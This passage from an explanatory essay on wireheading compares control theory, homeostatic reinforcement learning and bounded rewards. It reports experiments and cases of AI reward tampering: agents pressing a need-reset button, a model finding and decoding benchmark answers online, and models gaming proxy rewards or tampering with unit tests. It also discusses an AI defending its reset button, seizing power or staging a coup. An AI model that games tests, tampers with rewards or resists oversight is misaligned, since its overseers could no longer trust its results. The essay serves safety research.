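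In his 2009 essay, Powers weakens the distinction between innate and learned by proposing that any loop with a large and lasting error can reorganise itself. For example, if the body's own stores can't keep its glucose up, a higher system registers hunger and the animal looks for food in ways it has learned. If these fail, the food-seeking systems also reorganise.

Classical conditioning shows most clearly how PCT treats a cue. An animal shivers when its core temperature falls. If cold air on the skin always comes a few seconds before the fall, reorganisation can connect the feeling of cold air to the input of the shivering system. The air then produces the same perceptual signal as a real fall in core temperature, and the animal shivers in time to prevent one. A tone played before the cold air can become connected in the same way. It then produces a false but useful reading of core temperature,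 whereas in TD learning it would gain value.

### Rats that defend their food supply

In reinforcement theory, food makes a rat press a lever more often. In PCT, a lack of food makes the rat try things until something works, and after that it presses as often as it must to get the food it needs. Powers accepts that both accounts fit the early stage of learning.

Perceptual control theory and reinforcement theory make different predictions when rats must press a lever more times for each gram of food. In experiments by Collier and colleagues, rats that had to earn all their food ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000. They therefore pressed at most 500 times a day at the lower requirement and at least 20,000 times at the higher one. If reinforcement simply strengthened pressing, rats that got less food per press should have pressed less. Powers calls the result inexplicable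 in reinforcement theory.

Collier's results refute only a version of reinforcement in which every pellet is worth the same. Dayan's work on hungry and full rats showed that a TD model can make the reward from food depend on the animal's needs. Like Collier's rats, an agent using such a model would press thousands of times for a meal and stop when it was full, provided that the food was worth the effort.

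Powers also objects that rewarding one movement can't easily explain why a rat would then use a different one. A rat that has earned food by pressing a lever with its left paw may next press with its right, or back into the lever. In PCT, the rat controls its perception of the lever going down, using whatever movement works. A TD agent can match this if its possible actions include "press the lever", but then something else has to explain how it turns that action into movements.

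*Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* cites an experiment by the PCT researcher Richard Marken in which pressing a bar was as likely to lead away from the goal as towards it. Every press was equally reinforced, yet presses became more likely when progress was getting worse. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement simply strengthens a response. But a TD agent that could sense its direction could also learn this behaviour, because a random change of direction tends to help an agent heading the wrong way and hurt one that is on course.

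### What should happen with an electrode?

If an electrode raises a perception that a rat is controlling, the rat should press for stimulation until the perception reaches its reference and then stop. If the effect fades, the rat should press just often enough to keep the perception there. If each press raises the perception less, the rat should press more.

Other control loops should also interfere with lever pressing. Powers describes conflict as two higher systems sending different reference signals to the same lower system, which settles between the two and leaves both higher systems with lasting errors. A rat that stays at the lever gets hungrier and more tired, so the errors in the loops that control hunger and fatigue should grow until it leaves.

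If the current raised a reference rather than a perception, the rat would instead act as though it needed more of something, and might never get enough. Some theories of addiction include a change of this kind. *Drug addiction, dysregulation of reward, and allostasis* (2001) describes addiction as a spiral of worsening dysregulation in the brain's reward systems. Allostasis is the idea that the body stays stable partly by moving its set points.

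The septal rats that slowed down when they had the lever all day fit the simplest prediction. The hypothalamic rat that pressed for 26 hours fits only if the effect of each shock fades quickly. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) provides a better test. Mice pressed a lever to switch on a laser that made dopamine cells fire, usually for five seconds. They pressed as much in a second hour as in the first, with no sign of satiation. When each stimulation required three or five presses instead of one, they pressed more and got about as many stimulations as before. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the mice were controlling the rate of stimulation.

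Their other results make this less convincing.

| Change | Prediction if mice control the amount of stimulation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Each stimulation costs 3 or 5 presses | They press more | They pressed more |
| The cost rises by 5 presses after every stimulation | They press more, at least for a while | They soon pressed less |
| The laser pulses once a second instead of 50 times | They press more, to make up for it | They pressed less |
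| The stimulation stops | They press more at first | They pressed less immediately |

In another test, the laser stayed on while the mice held the lever down. They held it for shorter and shorter times and did not press more often. Perhaps they were controlling how often stimulation began rather than how much they got. That would explain the short presses, but not why the mice suddenly stopped pressing when the laser no longer worked. Rossi and colleagues know of no convincing explanation for the sudden stop. The evidence for control is also limited, since only four mice took part in the test with three and five presses.

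An observation by Olds is harder still to explain. In the rear of the hypothalamus, the sites where stimulation made rats eat more were usually the ones where they stimulated themselves fastest. If the current gave a rat a false perception of being full, the rat should have eaten less. If the current instead raised the reference for food, each press would have increased the rat's error, which according to Powers should have driven it to change what it was doing. Olds suggested that the current might have excited separate areas for hunger and reward, or reduced some competing drive.

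### Eggs that are too big

A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that attracts an animal more strongly than the natural one it resembles. Oystercatchers, for example, will try to sit on a giant model egg in preference to their own. Something similar may explain why many people find fast food hard to resist. Superstimuli are a problem for PCT because an egg that is too big should produce an error in a control loop with a reference for egg size.

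The usual explanation is that wild birds never met giant eggs, so nothing selected for a control loop that also rejects eggs that are too large. This could explain why a bird accepts a giant egg, but not why it prefers one, because a loop that responds only to eggs that are too small should be indifferent between an egg of the right size and a larger one.

A control system could prefer superstimuli if its reference were far above anything the bird normally meets. If a thermostat is set to 200 degrees in a house that its heater can warm only to 30, the heater runs at full power forever. The thermostat is still a control system, but it behaves like a temperature maximiser. Control theory can therefore accommodate superstimuli, but only if some loops never reach their reference under natural conditions. Such loops would also give a wireheader a lot to gain, even when they were working normally.

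### Governors in place of reward

*The Mind in the Wheel* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2025), a series of blog posts, brought a similar theory to readers interested in AI. It describes the mind as a collection of control systems called governors. One keeps the body from getting too cold and another from getting too hot. Others deal with hunger, pain or the need to urinate. Each governor "votes" for actions that would reduce its own error, and its vote gets stronger as the error grows.

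Slime Mold Time Mold denies that the brain represents value. In one thought experiment, a mouse lives in a cage where a red lever raises the temperature and a blue lever lowers it. When the cage got too hot, a mouse that learned only from reward and punishment would try the red lever, feel worse and give it a value of −1. It would then try the blue lever, feel better and keep pressing until it was too cold. The blue lever's value would fall to 0, and the mouse would sit in the cold without pressing either lever, since the red one still had a value of −1. A mouse with governors would learn what each lever does to its temperature and use whichever it needed.

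The mouse's problem arises because its state leaves out its own temperature. A Q-learner with separate values for hot and cold conditions would need only four numbers to solve it. Slime Mold Time Mold replies that the mouse would need thousands, because it would have to relearn the values for every kind of weather and mood. A learner that works out which features of a situation matter would not need to relearn them each time.

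Slime Mold Time Mold also proposes that something like Q-learning runs inside each governor, keeping a record of how actions affect its error. A fall in error then acts as a reward, so the theory has many rewards instead of one, and each is open to tampering. If a third lever warmed only the mouse's temperature sensor, the cold governor would record that lever as very effective at reducing its error.

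Byrnes replied to the whole series, agreeing that innate drives matter and that finding them should be a priority. But Byrnes thinks people choose between plans, which requires a common measure of how good each plan is. For example, someone may avoid drinking water now to avoid needing the toilet later. The governor for urination has no error yet, so it is hard to see why it would affect the choice. Byrnes also denies that changing tastes are evidence against the idea of value. A first doughnut can be delicious and a tenth unpleasant because eating when hungry and eating when full are different experiences, which a brain can value differently.

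The governors also seem to need a common scale, since the vote from hunger can outweigh the vote from cold only if the two can be compared. Slime Mold Time Mold say they don't yet know how the votes produce a choice.

### Old explanations in new words

One can describe almost any behaviour as reducing an error. Byrnes makes fun of this by saying that eating a sundae corrects a shortage of sugar and fat, enjoying a view corrects a shortage of views, and injecting heroin corrects a shortage of heroin. The heroin example is the one relevant to wireheading, and it explains nothing without independent evidence of the reference level.

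Slime Mold Time Mold discusses a study that illustrates the difficulty. Fourteen men ate about 1,500 calories of pizza when told to eat until comfortably full, and more than 3,000 when told to eat until they couldn't manage another bite. According to Slime Mold Time Mold, the hunger governor stopped voting in the first case once its error was near zero, and in the second a governor for pleasing the researchers took over until the satiety governor outvoted it. This is plausible, but we don't need control theory to say that the men ate more because the researchers asked them to.

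Psychologists have made a related complaint about PCT itself. In *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, Wilson (2016) accepts that behaviour depends on closed loops but calls PCT "an unconstrained model fitting exercise". Wilson's main example is a task in which people move both hands rhythmically. As people speed up, hands moving in opposite directions tend to switch to moving in the same direction. Marken's model didn't reproduce this switch, and Wilson thinks this is because Marken chose the wrong perceptions for the model to control.

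Marken replied in the comments that the theory's equations constrain it severely, and that researchers can use the test for the controlled variable to find out which perceptions to include. Researchers can also test whether an animal controls something without knowing how the animal perceives it, just as they study lever-pressing without explaining how a rat recognises a lever.

This is a good defence of the beaver experiment, because the loudspeaker test could have proved the hypothesis wrong. It is a weaker defence of explanations of addiction or ambition, because nobody has run a comparable test of them. Slime Mold Time Mold lists addiction among the things that governors don't yet explain, and says the first step is to show that a model of this kind can produce it.

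Byrnes would want evidence of the circuit itself. That evidence is good for certain hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, and a 2025 study of loneliness in rodents also provides it. But even the hunger neurons do not form a textbook control loop. Signals from an empty stomach excite them, signals from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them, and Byrnes sees no clear set point or comparator. If the brain has no separate reference, it isn't clear what it would mean for a drug to alter one.

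### Would governors make AI safer?

Slime Mold Time Mold argues that reward maximisers are dangerous mainly because they can never have enough reward, and recommends building AI from governors, which minimise errors, instead. If the US Postal Service built an AI that earned reward for each delivery, it would try to make as many deliveries as it could, by the thinnest possible definition of a delivery. An AI that minimised delivery times might still stage a coup to stop people from sending packages, but it could then stop acting. On this view, humans and other animals are also minimisers, and are happy to lie on a beach when all their errors are at zero.

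One commenter, Elf Hacker, asked why the AI would go to sleep when it could keep seizing matter to make sure that nobody ever sent another package. The answer depends on what the AI controls. A governor for current delivery times has no error left to correct, while one for the probability of a future delivery always has some.

Slime Mold Time Mold also warns against having a governor control a growth rate. A greenhouse AI that starts with one plant and is told to double the number every week would need about 4.5 quadrillion plants after a year.

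Byrnes doubts that the distinction between maximisers and minimisers means much, since maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative. Whether a task has an end matters more. Keeping a warehouse properly stocked does, but making as much money as possible doesn't, and companies are already trying to build AI that can make a lot of money. Anyone who builds an AI that stops when things are good enough will face competition from someone whose AI doesn't stop, so good behaviour by one design wouldn't remove the danger.

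Slime Mold Time Mold and Byrnes also disagree about whether control systems would seek power. Slime Mold Time Mold points out that people and animals spend much of their spare time resting, not gathering resources for later. Byrnes imagines that a mob boss has credibly threatened to kill Joe's children in ten years. Joe would start saving money, befriending the police and looking after his health, and he would avoid anything that might make him care less about his children. A control system could do all this, because foreseeing the threatened deaths gives it an error to correct now. Byrnes thinks most people don't pursue power like this because of their social and moral drives, which an AI would have only if someone worked out how to build them in.

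Byrnes's last worry is that a lazy AI might delete the part of its code that makes it lazy, because that would get slightly better results by its own standards. This assumes the AI would still act to gain a small improvement. A controller with no error would have no reason to change its code, but the thermostat with an accurate sensor never quite reached 20 degrees, so it always had some error left to correct.

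## Does a reward that can be satisfied remove the temptation?

In Slime Mold Time Mold's model, a fall in a governor's error serves as a reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) had already turned this idea into a mathematical theory, in which control theory defines the reward and reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that produces it. Once the agent has met its needs, no reward is left to collect, so a lever that produced this kind of reward might seem much less dangerous than the one Olds gave his rats.

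### Reward as relief

The theory describes the body as a set of quantities, such as temperature and blood glucose, each with a set point. The drive measures how far they all are from their set points:

$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i \lvert h_i^* - h_{i,t}\rvert^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the level of one quantity at time $t$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The constants $m$ and $n$ are both above 1, and $n$ is the larger. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

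$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

For example, let $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and needs nothing else. Its drive is 9. The first unit of food lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 5, and the next two units earn 3 and 1. A fourth unit would take the animal past its set point and earn −1. If the animal were also 3 units short of water, the first unit of food would earn only about 2.9, because thirst would keep the drive high. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in real animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

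An older theory by the psychologist Clark Hull also defined reward as drive reduction, but it could not explain learned reinforcers, such as a light that predicts food, because the light itself does not make an animal less hungry. In the newer theory, the light gains value by predicting food, which reduces the drive.

The theory can also explain actions taken before there is any error to correct. In one experiment, a distinctive cue always preceded the animals' daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm themselves in advance.

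Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to start warming itself at the cue, while its temperature was still correct, because this reduced its total deviation from the correct temperature over the following day. An ordinary thermostat would do nothing at that point. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals could also learn to prepare with a deliberate action, such as pressing a lever for warmth.

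Their simulations also bear on Slepnev's point that nobody can learn from a fatal mistake. An agent that started with no knowledge, 30 units from its set point, never went more than 40 units from it in a million steps. Each small step in the wrong direction brought a punishment, so the agent learned to turn back long before it reached an extreme.

The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated need. Keramati and Gutkin leave social rewards and novelty for future work. Later papers have applied it to salt appetite (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*) and to feeding over longer periods (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*).

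### Why the total has a ceiling

When we add up the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \cdots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

The total reward is a telescoping sum, equal to the drive at the start, $D_0$, minus the drive at the end. The drive is never negative, so the total can't exceed $D_0$. If needs grow back during the episode, the agent loses reward while they grow and gets the same amount back when it relieves them.

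With discounting, the drives along the way no longer cancel completely. Keramati and Gutkin consider paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero. The total reward for such a path is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\big[D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \cdots\big]$$

Any drive left at the end would lower the total further, so the ceiling is still $D_0$. The starting drive is fixed, so the agent can increase its total reward only by reducing the sum in brackets, which adds up the drive along the way and gives more weight to earlier steps. They prove that seeking reward and seeking stability are the same in this sense, since the policy that earns the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted deviations smallest.

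The result depends on discounting, as two paths from a drive of 4 show.

| Drive at each step | Rewards | Total without discounting | Total with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 3.80 |
| 4, 6, 4, 0 | −2, 2, 4 | 4 | 3.04 |

Without discounting, an agent has no reason to prefer the direct path, because gains and losses cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount future rewards. But their argument depends on rewarding the agent for changes in drive. An agent that instead lost reward at every step in proportion to its current drive would prefer the direct path even without discounting.

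### Sweetness without sugar

Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates the effect of food from its taste and smell, before digestion. If $\hat K_t$ is the estimated effect, the reward becomes

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat K_t)$$

The body's state still depends on what the food contains. An experiment with thirsty animals supports this separation between what reinforces behavior and what satisfies the body's need. The animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and made a yellow one deliver water instead. The animals switched to the yellow key if the water went into their mouths, but not if a tube carried it straight to their stomachs. Yet in other tests, it took the same amount of water to satisfy them by either route.

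If the estimate is wrong, the total reward no longer has a limit. Suppose the animal that is 3 units short of food eats saccharin, which tastes like one unit of food but provides none. The estimated drive falls from 9 to 4, so the animal receives a reward of 5. Its actual drive is still 9, so every further mouthful also earns 5. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their proof holds only if the estimates are right on average. Animals may also learn to correct for a misleading taste, as in Dayan's account of sweetness as a loan.

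They use a similar idea to explain overeating. In their model, very palatable food gives an extra reward $T$ that doesn't depend on the animal's needs. If the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and each portion supplies $K$ units of nourishment, the animal behaves as if its set point were higher by $T/2K$. With $T = 2$ and $K = 1$, it would overeat by one unit. In the simulations, agents with access to this food settled above their true set point. This shows what such a bonus would do, but it isn't independent evidence that one exists, because they added the bonus to produce overeating.

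Saccharin lets total reward exceed the ceiling because the animal receives credit for a change that hasn't happened. If an agent could instead reset the record of its needs to zero, the sum of its rewards would still telescope, because the same false record would determine its later rewards. The first reset would produce reward, but later resets would do so only for needs that had grown back.

### The case for goals with an upper limit

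*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) recommends giving AI goals that can be satisfied. Designers often reward an agent for having as much of something as possible. If they instead penalize both too much and too little, the agent has no reason to hoard. It also has less to gain from each goal, so it has less reason to take extreme action.

Having several such goals should also limit how far an agent pursues any one of them, provided that success at one can't make up for failure at another. An animal, for example, can't make up for a lack of water by eating more. Pihlakas wants safety goals to work this way too, with penalties that grow so steeply that no amount of success elsewhere makes a large violation worthwhile.

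Some goals, such as making money, have no natural upper limit. For these, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns. Suppose an agent values gold and silver each at the square root of the number of coins it has. A hundred gold coins and no silver are worth 10, while fifty of each are worth about 14, so the agent does better to collect both. But another coin of either kind always adds some value, so the agent's reward is never fully satisfied.

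Pihlakas presents several of the expected benefits as hypotheses and is cautious about reliability. In some experiments with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, agents did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. Pihlakas warns that even a single failure in testing might mean considerable risk if the agent ran for a long time in the real world.

To test these ideas, Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds with food, water, predators and coins. In most of them, the learning algorithms trained for about a million steps and were then tested on new layouts. The table compares them with random moves and hand-written rules. For DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method), the table shows results for the best of three network designs.

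| Task | Random moves | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water within a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini ate about as much as the handwritten rules when there was no upper limit, but did no better than an agent moving at random when they had to stay within a range. The rules scored well on both tasks, so staying within the range was possible. Training and testing on the same layout helped DQN a little, but its best average was still −72.91.

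These averages don't distinguish overeating from starving, and the language model had only one trial per task. Still, the averages show that writing a sensible limit into the reward is not enough to make a standard algorithm keep to it.

### Language models that forgot when to stop

In the grid worlds, an agent has to find food as well as decide when to stop eating. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the search for food by giving language models only numbers to manage. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to one or two quantities, each with a target of 100. The quantities also rose and fell at random. If a quantity was too high, the model could only wait.

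The tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024. When they had one quantity to manage, both models mostly kept it near its target. With two, they often managed well for a while and then began to increase one without limit. The table shows parts of one run by GPT-4o mini.

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A compared with its target | B compared with its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
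| 7 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

The model was still controlling A well at the end, so it had not become generally confused. The conversation was also far too short to fill its memory.

Another task rewarded the models for increasing two quantities, with diminishing returns for each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku balanced them reasonably at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first quantity, which ended at 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. Explicitly telling the models to balance the two helped but did not eliminate the problem.

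Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures look like those of a runaway optimiser. They suggest several possible causes, including a learned habit of maximising whenever the model is uncertain and a tendency to copy patterns from its own recent answers. Copying seems to fit the details better. In the run above, the model added 15, 20, 25, 30, then 35 to B, an easy series to continue. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini began repeating 2, 3, 4 and continued to the end, long after the resource had recovered enough for the model to take more.

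The published results include examples but no failure rates, so we can't tell how common each failure was. Newer models may also do much better. The models had not been trained on these limited rewards, so the test measures whether they can follow a goal with a limit, not what training on one would produce. The test also gave them no way to tamper with the reward.

### Three needs and a reset button

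Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested tampering directly. In the main task, an agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Success earns just under 1 if it is quick and 0.1 if it comes on the last step. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open things. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The drive is the sum of their squares:

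$$D(h) = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2$$

The drive therefore starts at $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, and the agent earns reward whenever the drive falls. For example, picking up the key removes the need to grasp, which earns about 0.25 at the start of an episode. These rewards guide the agent towards the goal.

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In half of the main comparisons, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the needs are inputs to the reward function.

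By the telescoping sum, the agent can't get more than 0.75 in reward from its needs in one episode, however often it presses. The first press can provide all of this. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent presses again seven steps later, the drive will have risen by about 0.006. The agent lost that much reward as the drive rose, and the second press restores it.

An episode is thus worth at most 0.75 if the agent never reaches the goal. The agent can do much better by pressing once and then solving the task. The shortest solution typically takes 17 steps, and reaching the goal that quickly is worth about 0.83 after discounting, on top of the 0.75 from the press. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the main task and found a solution worth at least 1.46 in every one. The best solutions included one or two presses.

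Metoyer trained agents with PPO in 20 runs per setting, each two million steps long, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end. Some settings used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal to a standard size within each batch of experience. The second task was similar, with a ball to collect behind the locked door.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
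|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Key and ball | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In the main task, the reset action cut the number of solved runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. With normalisation on, agents that had no needs and were rewarded only for reaching the goal did better, solving 11 of 20 runs.

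The nine unsolved runs without the reset (third row) failed instead because the agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again. This wasn't worthwhile either, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum, but PPO learned it anyway. The behavior became more common when needs grew faster, and it never persisted in the second task.

### Agents that hardly learned anything

Unlike Olds's rats, the agents with a reset button did not press obsessively. Their choices stayed close to random. Entropy, a measure of randomness, was typically between 1.84 and 1.94 in the main task, and the maximum for seven equally likely actions is 1.946. An agent acting at random would press the button on 14% of steps. These agents pressed it on 6 to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% when needs grew quickly.

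The agents usually picked up the key but opened the door in about one episode in six. Most episodes lasted nearly the full 640 steps. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93 to 96% of the 0.75 available, less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

Here, the policy with the most reward does the task, but PPO failed to find it. The reward therefore did not cause this failure in the way it did for the Q-learner, which gave up its task because the button gave a higher reward, 10. An analysis based only on what an ideal reward maximiser would do could not have predicted PPO's failure.

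Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a full episode, so it collects most of the available relief before it has learned anything. After that, it mostly uses the reward from its needs to learn when to press. The frequent small rewards for pressing may also drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, particularly when normalisation sets the scale for each batch.

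The arithmetic also suggests that picking up the key earns almost no reward just after a reset, because the need to grasp is then almost zero. An agent that presses by chance therefore loses the rewards that would have guided it to the door. This could explain why the needs stopped helping, but something like the drowning out would have to explain why the agents did worse than agents with no needs.

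With normalisation turned off, agents with a reset button failed, but so did agents with no needs, so the comparison did not settle the question. Metoyer also did not measure how much relief a fully random agent collects, or vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep its choices random. That setting could matter a great deal for agents that remain almost random.

Charging for each press restored the task. This test used the main task with slow-growing needs and normalisation on.

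| Cost of each press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. With a penalty of 0.1, PPO succeeded in every run, although more slowly than without the button. Metoyer had expected it to keep pressing and to solve about 3 of 20 runs.

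Metoyer calls this penalty modest, which is true for an agent that presses once. An agent acting at random would lose 9.1 over 91 presses, about nine times the most it can earn from the goal. The penalty gives it a strong reason to stop acting at random, which may be why the penalty worked so well. Designers could apply such a penalty only if they could detect every act of tampering.

Metoyer wrote down hypotheses before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. One was that agents would learn faster when their needs grew back than when their needs stayed satisfied. Another was that, among agents that reached the goal and later failed, at least a fifth would have partly learned the task first, but only 7 of 77 had. Most had reached the goal by chance and never learned to do it again, so the button seems to have prevented agents from learning the task more often than it made them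 lose what they had learned.

These results all come from two small grid worlds and, with minor variations, one PPO configuration. The software also missed door openings during the first training episode in each copy of the environment, and Metoyer doesn't know whether this affected the results. Other algorithms might avoid the failure.

### Safe in what sense?

A bounded reward could be called safe if cheating never earned more than doing the task. This was true in Metoyer's grids because reaching the goal earned a separate reward that the button could not supply. It isn't true if relief is the only reward. For the earlier agent with a drive of 4 and a discount rate of 0.9, the best path without cheating took the drive from 4 to 2 to 0 and earned 3.80. A reset takes the drive straight to 0 and earns 4. By Keramati and Gutkin's proof, the reset is then the better choice, because it is the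 shortest path to the set point as the agent measures it. The ceiling keeps the advantage of cheating small, but an ideal maximiser will choose the larger reward however small the difference.

The phrase could also mean that a learner will do the task whenever doing so yields the most reward. Metoyer's experiments provide a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute this as a general claim. They don't show how often the claim fails for other algorithms or in larger environments.

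A satisfied agent may do little harm, even if it has cheated. An agent rewarded for reducing a drive has nothing more to gain once that drive is zero. By contrast, the agent that Cohen and colleagues imagined could receive at most 1 at each step, but its total reward kept growing for as long as it protected its camera.

An agent whose drive is satisfied can still lose reward later, because the discounted sum includes a penalty for every moment when the drive is above zero. If its needs grow back, the agent has a reason to keep its reset button working and to stop people from removing the button. How far it would go depends on how well it can plan and what other goals it has. None of these experiments tested an agent that could plan to defend the button.

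## Do today's language models hack or seize their rewards?

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The text so far is the state, and each new token is an action.

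In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. In some systems, an AI judges the answers instead. For code, the reward often depends on unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes training on human or AI feedback as optimising a "compressed proxy" for what developers want. Unit tests are also a proxy, since code can pass them without working.

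### Training with and without a critic

PPO, the algorithm that Metoyer used in the grid worlds, trains a critic alongside the policy. When PPO is used to train a language model, the critic predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.3 for a partly written program. The model's next line makes the program look more likely to pass its tests, and the prediction rises to 0.8. With no discounting, the TD error is 0.5, so the algorithm strengthens the choice of that line before any reward arrives. The line works as a learned reinforcer, like the tone that followed the rat's lever press.

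Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$, its advantage, determines how much GRPO raises or lowers the probability of every token in that answer. If one answer in four passes the tests and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. If the answer passed because it tampered with the tests, GRPO makes the tampering more likely, along with everything else in the answer.

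Both methods learn from the difference between a reward and an expected reward, but GRPO's expectation is only the group's average. It stores no values, so nothing in an answer can become a learned reinforcer in the TD sense. Extinction works differently too. Suppose a model cheats on every attempt, and its developers then fix the loophole so that cheating earns 0. A critic that still predicts 1 produces an error of −1, which weakens the cheating. Under GRPO, all the answers in the group earn 0, their advantages are 0, and the habit stays until some answer does better. (This leaves out the small penalty that many systems add for moving away from the original model.)

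### Finding an exploit without an accident

Pretraining exposes a language model to text about graders, software tests and people who cheat on exams, so the model may try an exploit in a few of its answers before any reward has reinforced one, whereas the Q-learner first had to press its button by accident. Reinforcement can then make those answers common. A model that reasons in writing before it acts can also combine information into a plan it has never carried out.

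Anthropic found in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), reports two successful attempts and sixteen failures. An agent that acted at random would almost never find a plan with so many steps.

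Training a model on text can change its behaviour without any reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models on invented documents about what automatic graders reward. None of the documents showed a model acting on this information, but some models changed how they wrote code to suit the grader.

It is harder to show that a particular exploit was new to a model. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training, and that developers rarely publish the details.

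### Exploiting a proxy

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small safety test worlds into text to study proxy rewards under controlled conditions. Each world gives the agent a reward it can observe, and a hidden score measures how well the agent does what the designer wanted. They ran four models for 100 episodes each, with at most 50 steps per episode and no training on the worlds. The prompt listed the possible actions but didn't explain the goal.

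In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a square that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. Boat Race rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the designer wants it to complete laps. Tomato Watering has the same deceptive bucket as the tests by Opryshko and colleagues.

| World (observed reward / hidden score) | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
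|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile. It noted in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, but continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

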